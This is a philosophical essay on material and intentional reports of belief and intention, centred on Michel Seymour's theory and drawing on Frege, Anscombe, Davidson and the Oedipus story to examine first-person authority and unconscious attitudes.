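# Believing and intending without self-knowledge: material and intentional reports

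## What a report of belief or intention says

"Ann believes that it is raining" reports what philosophers call a propositional attitude, a state of mind with a content. The attitude is believing, and the content is that it is raining. Ann could have a different attitude with the same content, such as fearing that it is raining, or the same attitude with a different content, such as believing that the buses have stopped. People who speak different languages can also have attitudes with the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who might have expressed his belief in Italian but believed the same thing as an English speaker who believes that the earth moves.

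People often report beliefs and intentions, mostly to explain or predict what somebody does. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and believes that she will be at the party, we expect him to stay at home. But people also say that a dog thinks there is a cat in the tree, that a patient resents the brother he claims to adore, and that a computer program wants to win. We can't rely on these subjects to confirm the reports, and it is not obvious what, if anything, makes the reports true.

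A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is for the world to become a certain way. Intentions are like desires in this respect, but an intention is firmer than a want. Ann can want to go out and also want to stay in, but if she intends to go out, she has decided which to do.

Writers use the word "intentional" in three senses. Philosophers of mind call a state intentional when it is about something. Ann's belief about the weather is intentional in this sense, although she did not form it on purpose. In everyday English, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. Ann goes to the fridge intentionally if she goes because she wants a drink and believes there is one inside, but not if she is sleepwalking. The philosopher Michel Seymour uses the word in a narrower, technical sense in *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999). He calls a report intentional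 when the speaker assumes that the subject has first-person authority over the attitude (roughly, the standing that Ann normally has to say what she herself believes), and material when the speaker does not assume this. A claim such as "only creatures with language have intentional beliefs" may therefore be false in one sense and defensible in another.

### Two names for one man

Which name we use for a thing usually doesn't affect whether a sentence is true, but belief reports are different. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, treats the Superman stories as fact. Lois Lane has not yet learned that the hero Superman and her colleague Clark Kent are the same man. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, but "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" looks false, because she would reject the idea. Outside the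 report, changing the name doesn't affect the truth. If Superman is strong, then Clark Kent is strong, whatever Lois thinks.

The usual argument that the new report is false, and not just a misleading way of putting something true, relies on which sentences Lois would accept. According to a principle that Saul Kripke named disquotation, a person who sincerely, competently and on reflection accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Clark Kent is not strong", so she believes that he is not strong. If the swap were legitimate, she would also believe that he is strong, and we would have to accuse her of contradicting herself when she only lacks a piece of information about a colleague. A shorter argument uses a converse principle, that a person who on reflection refuses to accept a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Lois refuses to accept "Clark Kent is strong", so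 she does not believe that he is.

The converse principle is somewhat suspect. If it holds without exception, people never have beliefs that they sincerely disown, which rules out unconscious beliefs without examining any cases. Neither principle helps with a creature that understands no sentences.

Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, held that a correct report has to indicate the subject's mode of presentation, the way she thinks of the thing. Lois thinks of one man in two ways, as the hero she admires and as the colleague she works with. On Frege's theory, the two names inside the that-clause stand for these ways of thinking instead of the man, so swapping them changes what the sentence is about. One can keep modes of presentation and drop this account of names by holding only that the truth of a report with "believes" depends on how the subject thinks of the thing as well as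 on which thing it is.

We often report beliefs without regard to how the believer thinks of the people or things the belief is about. Jane points at Clark Kent and tells a visitor, "Lois believes that he is strong." Jane picks out the man in her own way, for the visitor's benefit, and her report may well be true. Or a physicist says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem." His word "I" doesn't indicate how Alice thinks of him, and it would be bizarre to object that she does not think of him as "I". Such reports remain a problem for Frege's simple theory.

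Philosophers call a reading of a report *opaque* if replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether the report is true, and *transparent* if it can't. The same sentence can often be read both ways. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is false on the opaque reading and true on the transparent one, so two people who disagree about it may have different readings in mind. Transparency allows us to swap words for the same thing, but not to report that a person believes everything their beliefs imply in formal logic. In formal logic a falsehood implies every sentence, so, as Seymour points out in *Two Concepts of Belief*, a single false belief would make a person believe everything.

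A related pair of terms, *de re* ("of the thing") and *de dicto* ("of what is said"), marks whether a report ties the subject to a particular object. To adapt an example of Seymour's, Ann may believe that the president of the United States is mortal merely because she thinks whoever holds the office will die some day. She need not know who that is, and a report of this belief is de dicto. Now suppose she sees a man in the distance and judges that he is mortal. If he happens to be the president, we can report de re that she believes of the president that he is mortal, even if she has no idea what his job is. People confuse this distinction with the one between transparent and opaque readings because de re reports are usually read transparently and de dicto reports opaquely. But opacity concerns which words we may swap in a report, not whether the belief is tied to a particular thing.

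Reports of intention work in the same way. Suppose Ann intends to take the umbrella by the door, which belongs to her neighbour. The report "Ann intends to take her neighbour's umbrella" is true on the transparent reading, because that is the umbrella she means to take, but false on the opaque reading if she thinks it is her own. The opaque reading is the one that matters when the neighbour accuses her of theft.

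### Why nobody asks Ann for evidence

If Ann says that it is raining, we can ask how she knows. If she says that she *believes* that it is raining, asking for evidence sounds odd, and replying "no, you don't" sounds worse. But someone else who claims that Ann believes it is raining ought to be able to point to evidence, such as her putting on a raincoat.

Ann's special standing here is called first-person authority. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes it this way: when people say what they currently believe, want or feel, others tend to defer to them and normally ought to. This is puzzling because whether Ann has a certain belief is as much a contingent fact as whether there is water on her roof, and it is not clear why her word should carry so much more weight about her belief than about her roof.

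Part of the answer may lie in how Ann arrives at what she says. Gareth Evans, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), observed that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I attend to the same things as I would if they asked whether there will be one. I consider armies and governments, not myself. In the same way, Ann finds out whether she believes that it is raining by looking out of the window. A sincere statement like this, which expresses her belief and does not rest on evidence about herself, is an *avowal*, a term that Winokur takes from Gilbert Ryle. Someone who demands her evidence for having the belief treats her as if she had been observing herself, when she was looking at the weather.

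Philosophers disagree about where the authority comes from. Most think we each have some privileged way of knowing our own minds. On a view sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, the authority is a feature of our social and linguistic practice, and someone who contradicts an ordinary "I believe that it's raining" has failed to grasp the practice. Winokur argues that an avowal is authoritative because the speaker displays her state of mind in making it, whether or not she also knows in some special way that she has it.

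On any of these accounts, authority is much weaker than infallibility. A person would be infallible about her beliefs if she could not be mistaken in thinking that she had one, and omniscient about them if having a belief were enough for knowing that she had it. Few if any contemporary philosophers claim that we are infallible or omniscient about all our states of mind, and the Stanford entry on self-knowledge gives a simple counterexample to both. Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. In fact she trusts her mother. So Kate has a false belief about her own attitude, and she does not know about the attitude she actually has.

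First-person authority survives such cases because it holds only under normal conditions. It can lapse, for example, when the speaker is insincere, is under cognitive strain, does not understand the words she uses, or has made a slip of the tongue (Winokur). It also mostly concerns present attitudes, since we can misremember past ones. McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, objects that the accounts of Donald Davidson and Tyler Burge leave no room for an ordinary speaker who fails to know her own mind, although we sometimes say this of each other and seem to be right. He wants an account that preserves first-person authority and allows those remarks to be true, which seems reasonable.

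People also have less authority about the *reasons* for their attitudes than about the attitudes themselves. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, people said they preferred one product for its quality, when the products were all alike and its position relative to the others had apparently influenced them. Wilson later conceded that such findings bear on the unconscious sources of people's decisions and leave open how well people know their current states. A shopper who is wrong about why she prefers a product can still be the person to ask whether she prefers it.

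In another version of Kate's story, the therapist is right. Kate has distrusted her mother for years, but before the session she did not think of herself as distrusting her. Afterwards she does, and if the therapist is reliable she may even know it, which gives her reflexive self-knowledge (knowledge that one has a given attitude). She still lacks authority, because she says "I distrust my mother" on an expert's word, much as she might report a friend's distrust, and she would withdraw the claim if he withdrew the diagnosis. So having an attitude, representing oneself as having it and having authority over it are three different things, and Seymour's intentional reports require all of them.

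### States that do a job

The most influential reason to think that somebody could have the attitude and nothing more comes from functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines this as the doctrine that what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not what the system is made of. On this view, Ann's belief that it is raining is a *functional state*. The sight of a wet street tends to produce it, it leads her to infer that the washing is getting wet, and together with a wish to stay dry it makes her fetch an umbrella. Someone who has the same belief but likes to sing in the rain may leave the umbrella at home, so one cannot simply equate the belief with a habit of carrying an umbrella. Neurons may play the belief's role in Ann, and something else could play it in a Martian or an android.

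That description does not mention Ann's believing that she believes it is raining. A state could apparently play the same role in a creature without the concept of belief, and on the functionalist's account that creature would believe that it is raining without being able to know that it believes this. Some functionalists do include self-knowledge in the role. Sydney Shoemaker holds that a state is pain only if it tends to cause the belief that one is in pain, but he restricts this condition to creatures that have the necessary concepts and are considering the question, so a creature without those concepts could still be in pain. He also argues that a rational being with the concept of belief could not fail to know its own beliefs. Functionalists have a further problem with people who do report their own beliefs, because it is disputed whether Ann's avowals or her actions should decide what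 she believes when the two conflict.

Ned Block worried that if functionalists define the roles of mental states loosely enough, systems with no mind at all, such as the economy of Bolivia, could fill them. If they define the roles so tightly that only human psychology fits, they also exclude animals and Martians. Other philosophers, Davidson among them, object that a belief is something that makes sense of behaviour by the standards of reason, and that no list of causes and effects will capture this. So fitting some functional description does not by itself show that a system believes anything.

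Can a report of belief or intention be literally true of a system that has no first-person authority over what it believes or intends? People mean it literally when they say that Ann wants to reach the sea, and Ann can say for herself what she wants. Nobody takes the same report literally when it is about a river.

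## Seymour's two kinds of report

Seymour borrowed the words "material" and "intentional" from Elizabeth Anscombe. In a 1965 paper, reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe 1981), she discussed verbs such as "aim at", "worship" and "see". Unlike "bite", these verbs can take an object that does not exist, as when the Greeks worshipped Zeus.

In Anscombe's main example, a man aims at what he takes to be a stag, but it is really his father. A report that the man aimed at his father is right in one sense and wrong in another. Anscombe calls the stag the *intentional object* of the man's aim, because "a stag" is the description under which he was aiming. The father is the *material object*, whether or not the shot hits him.

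Since there was no stag, Anscombe looks for another description under which the man was aiming, one that fits something that was there. He was aiming at a dark patch against the leaves, and the dark patch was his father's hat with his father's head in it. Any other true description of that thing also gives the material object of his aim. If the man had hallucinated the whole scene and happened to hit his father, his father would not have been the material object of his aim. People who worship an idol may materially worship a piece of wood, though they would not accept that description. A material object need not be made of matter, since even a debt of five dollars can be the material object of a thought.

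Seymour stretches Anscombe's contrast in two ways. First, Seymour applies it to whole reports of belief, while Anscombe applies it to the objects of verbs. By her definition, "believe" is not an intentional verb, though "believe ... to be a scoundrel" is. Second, Anscombe makes material objects depend on intentional ones. The hunter's father counts as the target only because the hunter was aiming at the dark patch, and anyone who materially sees a thing must also see something in the intentional sense. Seymour thinks that a dog can have material beliefs without any intentional ones. Anscombe's hunter is not a precedent for this, because he knows what he was trying to shoot.

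### The 1992 test

Seymour already distinguished material from intentional uses of belief sentences in *Les énoncés de croyance et l'énigme de Kripke* (1988). In *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* (1992), he gave a test for material belief. Pierre materially believes that London is pretty if London would have to be pretty for his actions to get him what he in fact wants. Suppose he wants a weekend somewhere pretty and buys a ticket to London. The trip will give him what he wants only if London is pretty, so he materially believes that it is, whatever he would say if we asked him.

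Seymour defends the words "only if". London has to be pretty for Pierre to get his weekend, but that isn't enough, because the train may not run. The test also allows for false beliefs. If London is ugly, Pierre will be disappointed, but it is still true that he would have got what he wanted only if London had been pretty. The condition has to be about what *would* happen, because in elementary logic "Pierre gets what he wants only if p" is automatically true whenever he does not get what he wants. The test would then count a disappointed Pierre as believing every sentence.

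A similar problem remains despite this precaution. Ann wants a drink and goes to the fridge. Going there would get her a drink only if there were one inside, so on the test she believes that there is, which is the right result. But it would also get her a drink only if the floor held, gravity kept working and the kitchen air contained enough oxygen to keep her conscious. On the test she believes all of this, even if she has never heard of oxygen. By the same reasoning, a cook who lit a fire in 1400, before oxygen was discovered, believed that the air contained it.

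The problem is worse for mathematical truths. There is no possible situation in which 7 is not prime, so there is none in which Ann gets her drink and 7 is not prime. On the usual way of understanding such conditionals, that is enough to make it true that she would get her drink only if 7 were prime. The same reasoning applies to every mathematical truth and every creature that wants something, so a toddler who reaches for a biscuit would count as believing even theorems that nobody has proved yet.

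Seymour could accept some of these results. We can naturally say that Ann takes it for granted that the floor will hold, and he wants material reports to go beyond what a subject could recognise. But if everybody believes that 7 is prime whatever they do, reporting that belief cannot explain what anyone does. Seymour also calls his formula a partial elucidation, which would be a good defence if he used it only to rule beliefs out. But he uses it to attribute them, saying both in 1992 and in *Two Concepts of Belief* that we can credit a dog with a belief as long as its behaviour fits the formula.

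The test also excludes beliefs that people plainly have. Ann takes an umbrella because she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. She will stay dry whether or not it is raining, so it is false that she would get what she wants only if it were raining. If we treat the test as a definition, then, she does not believe that it is raining. To avoid this result, we could credit her with a further wish not to carry an umbrella needlessly, but she may have no such wish.

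Both problems arise because the test leaves out what produces the behaviour. Suppose instead that a subject materially believes that p if it is in a state that tends to arise from signs that p and that, given its wants, leads it to act in ways that would tend to satisfy those wants if p were true. Ann goes to the fridge because she saw someone put a bottle there, and she would otherwise have gone to the tap. No state that arose from signs that 7 is prime helps to send her to the fridge. This also solves the umbrella problem, because the wet street put her in a state that makes her take the umbrella, and taking it keeps her dry if it is raining.

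This repair turns a test of behaviour into a test for a functional state, but it is still not quite good enough. "There is a drink in the fridge and 7 is prime" is true in exactly the same possible situations as "there is a drink in the fridge". Signs of believing one are therefore signs of believing the other, and the test can't separate them. Seymour could treat the longer sentence as a clumsy report of the same belief, but he would then have to stop us from concluding that Ann believes that 7 is prime. In 1999 he says that we may credit people with only those consequences of their beliefs that we, as reporters, want to assume. That blocks the conclusion, but it doesn't tell us which consequences to assume. The repaired test also sets no lower limit on how simple a state may be, so a thermostat might pass.

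Both versions take the subject's wants as given. Someone who sees Ann at the fridge could conclude that she wants a drink and believes there is one inside, or that she wants to check the light and believes it is broken. Her behaviour supports attributing a belief to her only if we also assume a want. Seymour offers no matching test for wants, although he says that desires have material and intentional readings too.

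### From assent to authority

In the 1992 paper Seymour first describes intentional beliefs as dispositions to assent to a sentence, then tries to build them out of material ones. Pierre intentionally believes that London is pretty if he materially believes it and materially believes that he believes it. Both beliefs must be *basic*, meaning that the reporter has not derived them from Pierre's other beliefs. If Pierre accepts "Hesperus is a planet", a reporter who knows that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus might conclude that Pierre believes that Phosphorus is a planet, but this belief would not be basic. If Pierre draws Venus when asked to draw a planet, Seymour thinks that we can attribute both beliefs to him directly from what he does, which makes them basic.

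Seymour admits that this definition would fail if somebody could have the basic belief that she believes a sentence without being disposed to assent to the sentence itself. He finds such a case hard to imagine. But Kate may be one after the therapist's correct diagnosis, if her distrust involves a belief that her mother is unreliable. She now accepts that she has this belief, but if a friend asks her whether her mother is reliable, she may still say "of course", and mean it. Seymour suggests that in cases of repression the disposition to assent is repressed too. I doubt that this helps with Kate, who accepts the diagnosis openly.

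Kate no longer causes trouble in *Two Concepts of Belief*, where Seymour makes first-person authority the criterion.

Seymour reached this criterion gradually. In *Indirect Discourse and Quotation* (1994), he applied the distinction to the verb "said". If we report materially what Galileo said, we can use any sentence that is true under the same conditions as his. If we report it intentionally, we imply that Galileo would be disposed to assent to our sentence if he knew our language. In 1992 Seymour had called material reports "perfectly extensional", meaning that we could always swap one name for another for the same thing. In 1994 he called them only "quasi transparent" and allowed swaps under certain restrictions. By 1999 he held that neither kind of report is fully transparent or fully opaque. He also no longer identified intentional belief with dispositions to assent, which he now treated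 as only the beginning of an explanation of authority.

Seymour also changed his rule on translation. In 1992 an intentional report had to keep the very sentence that the subject believes, so a French speaker reporting someone's belief in "London is pretty" had to leave that sentence in English. In 1999 the reporter may use any language, as long as the subject would accept the report if she understood it. This is much closer to how people talk, but it weakens Seymour's answer to a puzzle of Kripke's. Kripke's Pierre grows up in France and accepts "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, does not realise that it is the same city, and accepts "London is not pretty". In 1992 Seymour answered that Pierre contradicts himself only materially, because intentionally he believes one French sentence and one English sentence, and we get a contradiction only by translating. If intentional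 reports allow translation, we have to ask whether Pierre would accept "London is pretty" as a report of his French belief once he understood how "Londres" translates. He would probably change his mind about one of the beliefs instead.

The 1992 paper describes two sorts of belief, but in 1999 Seymour insists that he is distinguishing two sorts of *report*. Even if every human belief came with self-knowledge, he argues, we could still make material reports, because a speaker can say what someone believes and leave the self-knowledge out. Both kinds of report may describe functional states, with intentional reports picking out a special group of them. He also declines to say whether there is any fact of the matter about what people believe. So we can't settle whether a dog literally believes something by classifying the report as material.

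The kind of report depends on what the speaker assumes, so two people can both say "Ann believes that it is raining" and make different kinds of report. If Ann turns out to lack authority over the belief, the speaker who assumed she had that authority was mistaken, while the other may still be right. Someone who makes a material report isn't counting on the subject to know her own belief, but she may know it. Seymour writes in one passage that material reports can be true if and only if the subject is unaware of the belief. He can't mean this, since he says in the next sentence that they report what a person believes whether or not she knows it.

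### Raincoats and whales

Pierre believes that Leonard Cohen's raincoat is blue. Somebody points at a blue raincoat, which happens to be Cohen's, and says, "Pierre believes that this is blue." Seymour counts the sentence as a true material report even if Pierre doesn't know whose coat it is and would not agree that *this* is blue. The word "this" does not by itself make the report material, because the speaker might be assuming that Pierre would agree if he stood in front of the coat. In that case the report could be intentional.

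The raincoat example looks like an ordinary de re report, so Seymour needs another to show that material reports can also be de dicto. A woman has heard that whales are mammals and readily says so. But whenever she sees a whale, she takes it for a big fish and exclaims, "This sort of animal is not a mammal!" Seymour concludes that she materially believes that whales are not mammals, although she would reject that report and intentionally believes the opposite. He classes the report as de dicto because "Whales are not mammals" contains no name and no word like "this". His example of a de re intentional report is the man who sees the president in the distance and judges that he is mortal. If both examples work, material and intentional reports can each be either de re or de dicto.

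The whale example is less convincing than the one about the president. The woman points at an animal and makes a claim about its kind, and the reporter replaces "this sort of animal" with "whales". We could call this a de re belief about a kind of animal, in which case the reporter has done much the same thing as with the raincoat. Seymour also mentions people who have not noticed what follows from their beliefs. Someone may believe that her train leaves at noon and takes three hours, without working out that she will arrive at three. A report that she believes she will arrive at three would be both material and de dicto, though many of us would rather say that she hasn't realised it yet.

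Seymour can more easily separate his distinction from the one between opaque and transparent readings. If a woman says that she is going to see a doctor, and she knows that "physician" means the same, we can report intentionally that she believes she is going to see a physician. So intentional reports let us substitute some terms with the same meaning. Sentences about what is possible or necessary can also be opaque without being about anyone's mind.

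Intentional beliefs need not be conscious, either. Ann intentionally believes that Paris is in France even while she is thinking about her umbrella, as long as she would recognise the belief if the question came up. And people can reject a material report even when nothing unconscious is involved, as Pierre may do just because he is badly informed about coats.

Some philosophers distinguish belief from *acceptance*, the act of taking a sentence to be true. Seymour thinks acceptance might help to explain first-person authority. Perhaps accepting "I believe that p" is like making a stipulation, and the speaker knows it is true because she made it true, much as a chairman who declares a meeting open knows that it is open. But philosophers who draw this distinction usually recognise only one kind of belief and treat acceptance as something else, whereas Seymour wants two readings of the verb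 "believe".

### Why a belief might need a sentence

To explain the two readings, Seymour starts from David Kaplan's work on words like "I". "I" has the same *linguistic meaning* whoever uses it, roughly "the person uttering this". Its *content*, which is what it contributes to the conditions under which a sentence is true, changes with the speaker. When Ann says "I", the content is Ann. Seymour extends the distinction to nearly all words. He takes a word's linguistic meaning to be a paraphrase that a competent speaker might give to explain what she is talking about, and it can vary from person to person. One speaker may explain "man" as "rational animal" and another as "featherless biped", although they apply the word to the same creatures.

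He then adds that a belief report relates the subject to a sentence, which is why he calls his account a sentential theory. In the 1992 version, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" means roughly that Pierre believes some sentence that translates as "London is pretty". A sentence has both a linguistic meaning and a content. An intentional report relates Pierre to the linguistic meaning, and a material report relates him to the content. This explains why material reports let us replace "Jocasta" with "his mother", which has the same content but a different linguistic meaning. It also explains how we can use a sentence to report the belief of a dog that understands no sentences.

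Seymour thinks this also explains first-person authority. A competent speaker knows the linguistic meaning of her words but may not know their content, just as Pierre does not know which coat is Cohen's. However, knowing what a sentence means is different from knowing that one believes it. Before she saw the therapist, Kate understood "my mother is unreliable" but did not know that she believed it.

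In *Two Concepts of Belief* Seymour also argues in the other direction. Belief reports have two uses and the sense of a sentence has two layers, and he takes this match as evidence that belief reports relate people to sentences. The match is suggestive, but a follower of Frege can produce one without appealing to sentences, by saying that an intentional report relates the subject to a mode of presentation and a material report relates him to the thing presented.

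From the sentential theory Seymour derives his most ambitious claim, that a creature without language has no intentional beliefs. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone who intentionally believes something has first-person authority over the belief, so she knows that she has it.
2. Belief reports relate the believer to a sentence.
3. So when she knows that she has the belief, she represents herself as related to a sentence.
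4. Only a creature with language can do that.

The conclusion covers simple beliefs as well as sophisticated ones. Most people would agree that nobody without a language could believe that low interest rates help regional development. Seymour thinks the same is true of intentionally believing that snow is white. He grants that authority alone doesn't establish this, since it might rest on some wordless access to one's own mind. His argument also depends on there being material reports, because otherwise every dog that seems to believe something would be a counterexample.

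The third step is the weak point. The second step concerns how we report beliefs, and Seymour himself says that a sentential theory of reports does not tell us what beliefs are. "The parcel weighs five kilos" relates a parcel to a number, but someone who lifts the parcel can know how heavy it is without thinking of a number. Similarly, a creature might know what it believes without representing any sentence, even if we need a sentence to report the belief. A defender could reply that we understand first-person authority only through avowals, and that avowals are made of words. That may be right, but this argument rests on avowals and works equally well without the sentential theory.

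On Noam Chomsky's view, children can learn a language only because they already have tacit beliefs about the rules of grammar. If beliefs required language, children would need a language before they could learn one. Gilbert Harman had raised an objection of this kind. Seymour has a good answer, which is that the child's beliefs about grammar are material. The child can't state the rules and has no authority over these beliefs, so the child can have them before learning a language.

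He also limits the claim to belief, judgement, thought and knowledge that something is the case. Somebody who drinks wine for the first time may know what she is tasting, in the sense that she is aware of the taste, without being disposed to assent to any description of it, whether as a Cabernet Sauvignon from the Napa Valley, as wine, or even as a liquid. Seymour says that she might not need a language at all. But if she can have authority over an experience without words, then authority as such does not require language, and his case about belief depends entirely on the sentential theory. He does not list wants or intentions, so his argument leaves open whether a creature without language could have authority over what it wants.

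### The wrong words or no access

The word "material" covers two rather different situations. In the first, the subject has ordinary authority over a belief, but the reporter describes it in words the subject would not use. Pierre knows that he believes Cohen's raincoat is blue, and he would tell us so. He rejects our report only because he doesn't know that the coat in front of us is Cohen's. Similarly, the woman who mistakes whales for fish can tell us what she thinks of "this sort of animal". In the second situation, the subject does not accept the report in any wording. This is true of people with repressed beliefs and of dogs.

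To separate these situations, we can ask whether the subject would accept some wording of the report on her own authority, without first having to learn something about her own mind. If so, the original report was material only because of the reporter's choice of words. If not, the subject lacks access to the belief. By this test, Kate lacks access even after her therapy.

Unnoticed consequences don't fit neatly into either group. The traveller who hasn't worked out her arrival time can avow her beliefs about the train, but "I will arrive at three" isn't just another way of putting them, because she would have to do a sum before she accepted it. The reporter has arguably added a belief to the ones she has.

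In 1992 Seymour drew something close to this distinction, using the notion of a basic belief. When a reporter replaces one name with another because of what he himself knows, the belief he reports is usually not basic. The dog's belief is basic because we infer it from what the dog does. Seymour no longer uses this notion in 1999. It would not have fully captured the distinction, because Pierre's drawing of Venus makes "Phosphorus is a planet" a basic belief even if he only ever calls the planet Hesperus.

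The difference matters because only a lack of access to the belief shows that someone can have it without knowing it. Seymour says material reports tell us what a person believes "whether she knows it or not". The raincoat example doesn't illustrate this, although it seems to, because Pierre knows what he believes and is only ignorant of a fact about a coat. Oedipus is harder to classify. Seymour explains his rejection of the report that he wants to marry his mother by repression, but a reporter could produce the same report simply by replacing "Jocasta" with "his mother".

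## Oedipus marries his mother

In Sophocles' version, the king and queen of Thebes abandoned their baby son Oedipus, and he grew up in Corinth believing that the king and queen there were his parents. When an oracle told him that he would kill his father and marry his mother, he left Corinth to avoid them. On the road he quarrelled with a stranger and killed him. The stranger was Laius, his real father. Oedipus went on to Thebes and married Laius's widow, Jocasta, who was his mother.

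Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. He would have denied wanting to marry his mother, and had left home to avoid doing so. In *Two Concepts of Belief*, Seymour counts the report "Oedipus wanted to marry his mother" as materially true, but he gives two different explanations of why Oedipus would reject it.

"Believing and intending without self-knowledge" first appeals to repression. It derives the report from the fact that Jocasta happens to be Oedipus's mother, but then calls this swap of names irrelevant. On this account, Oedipus rejects the report because he represses the belief, and we could have discovered the repressed desire just by watching what he does. Later, the paper explains the case without repression. Oedipus believes that he is going to marry Jocasta, she is his mother, and so he has a de re material belief about his mother. In this version, he is merely ignorant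 of a fact, like Pierre with Cohen's raincoat.

These explanations fit two different men. The ignorant Oedipus has an ordinary want, which he could avow by saying "I want to marry Jocasta". The report that he wants to marry his mother is true because he has this want and because of a fact about his birth that he has never thought of. We can use any other description of Jocasta, and say that he wants to marry Laius's widow or the woman who gave birth to him. These reports are literally true, since he has the want and we only choose the wording. The repressing Oedipus also unconsciously takes Jocasta to be his mother, and that is part of why he wants her. Substituting one description of Jocasta for another can't show that he has this unconscious belief, so only his case requires us to posit an unconscious mind.

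We could not easily tell the ignorant Oedipus from the repressing one by watching them, since both court Jocasta and both are indignant at the report. We would have to know what they would do in other circumstances. Suppose a messenger convinces each of them, before the wedding, that Jocasta is his mother. The ignorant Oedipus calls the wedding off and admits that the woman he wanted to marry was his mother. The repressing Oedipus may call it off too, but he denies that her being his mother had anything to do with the attraction.

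We also can't always replace "his mother" with "Jocasta" when reporting what Oedipus wants. He wants *not* to marry his mother, but it doesn't follow that he wants not to marry Jocasta. When he left Corinth, he was thinking of the queen there, or perhaps of whoever his mother might be, and he had no such wish about Jocasta, whom he had never met.

### One act under many descriptions

Marrying is an act, so we can also ask what Oedipus intended. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), pointed out that a single act has many descriptions, and the agent may know some of them and not others. A man who knows that he is sawing a plank may not know that he is sawing Smith's plank, or that he is making a squeaky noise. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the same point about Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, in the same action, unintentionally struck his father.

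It follows that we can't sort actions themselves into intentional and unintentional ones. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, uses the example of Hamlet, who intentionally kills the man hiding behind a curtain. The man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius. There is only one killing, so if "intentional" applied to the killing itself, the killing would be both intentional and not. We avoid the contradiction by saying that the killing is intentional *under the description* "killing the man behind the curtain" but not under the description "killing Polonius".

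Anscombe finds the right descriptions by asking "Why?", in the sense that calls for a reason. If we ask Oedipus why he is marrying Jocasta, he might answer that he wants to be king. If we ask why he is marrying his mother, he will say that he didn't know he was, so he has no reason to give. The question also doesn't apply if he knows what he is doing only because he has noticed himself doing it. And it usually doesn't apply to a movement whose cause he can identify only by observing himself or guessing, such as the jerk people sometimes give when falling asleep.

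On Anscombe's view, people know what they are intentionally doing *without observation*. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces the idea to Wittgenstein, who noted that we know how our limbs are arranged without looking. Anscombe extended it to intentions. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting this from her poor marks. But she may instead be announcing a plan to fail, perhaps to annoy her parents, and then she doesn't need the marks as evidence.

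Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, gives the example of a teacher who has planned what to write on the board and knows what she will write before she starts. This knowledge can't come from sensations in her arm, since she feels those only once she has begun to move. Anscombe calls it practical knowledge and describes it, in a phrase from Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". The teacher's plan causes the words to appear on the board, while an observer has to see the words to know what she is writing. Her statement of what she is doing therefore resembles an avowal, but it is also a claim about the board, so it can be false if her chalk breaks.

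On this account "Oedipus intended to marry his mother" is false, but "the woman Oedipus intended to marry was his mother" is true. In the false sentence, "his mother" is part of what he was setting out to do, while in the true one we use it only to pick out the woman. Davidson has a similar example from later in the story, when Oedipus intentionally looks for the killer of Laius. Since Oedipus is the killer, we can also say that the killer of Laius intentionally looks for the killer of Laius. But Oedipus does not intend that the killer of Laius should look for himself.

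### Are intentions harder to report materially?

Intention is no harder than belief if the only obstacle is the reporter's choice of words. "Oedipus intended to marry his mother" is true on its transparent reading, as is the report that Ann intended to take her neighbour's umbrella. We avoid saying it because most hearers would think we were describing what he was trying to do. But "Oedipus believed that he was marrying his mother" is misleading in much the same way.

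Seymour lets a reporter credit people with some consequences of their beliefs, even ones they haven't noticed. We can't do this with intentions, even when the agent knows what the consequences are. Anscombe describes a man who pumps water to a house, knowing the water will poison the people inside. He says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If he is telling the truth, he knows he is poisoning them but isn't doing it intentionally in Anscombe's sense, because poisoning them is neither his aim nor his means to it.

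It is also harder when the subject has no access to the attitude. A belief might influence what someone does without her knowing she has it. But on Anscombe's view, as Newstead explains it, an action is not intentional under a description if the agent fails to recognise it as her own under that description. So the repressing Oedipus might unconsciously believe that he is marrying his mother, and want to, without intending it. A therapist could tell him about his motive, but he, like Kate, would still have no first-person authority over it.

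Davidson's early account requires less. A person acts with an intention if a want and a belief that make sense of the action also cause it "in the right way", whether or not she knows about the want or the belief. (He later gave up hope of saying what the right way was without using the idea of intention again.) He does think that she must know what she is doing under *some* description, but this condition is easy to meet. People who can't say how their fingers move when they tie their shoelaces still know that they are moving them in whatever way it takes. The repressing Oedipus knows that he is marrying Jocasta, so Davidson's account allows that he is marrying her with the unconscious intention of marrying his mother.

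### Ten carbon copies

Davidson also thought he had a counterexample to Anscombe. The claim at issue, as Kirley (2022) puts it in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, is that, necessarily, an agent is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it. Davidson imagines a man writing on a stack of paper with carbon sheets in between, pressing hard because he wants ten legible copies. He can't see the lower sheets and isn't at all confident that the writing is getting through. If it is, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is.

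The example first appeared in a 1971 essay, and Davidson used it again in a 1974 lecture. It was very influential. Kneer writes in *Success and Knowledge in Action* that philosophers have almost universally rejected Anscombe's thesis because of it. Ozaltun reports in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* that for a while philosophers stopped trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge.

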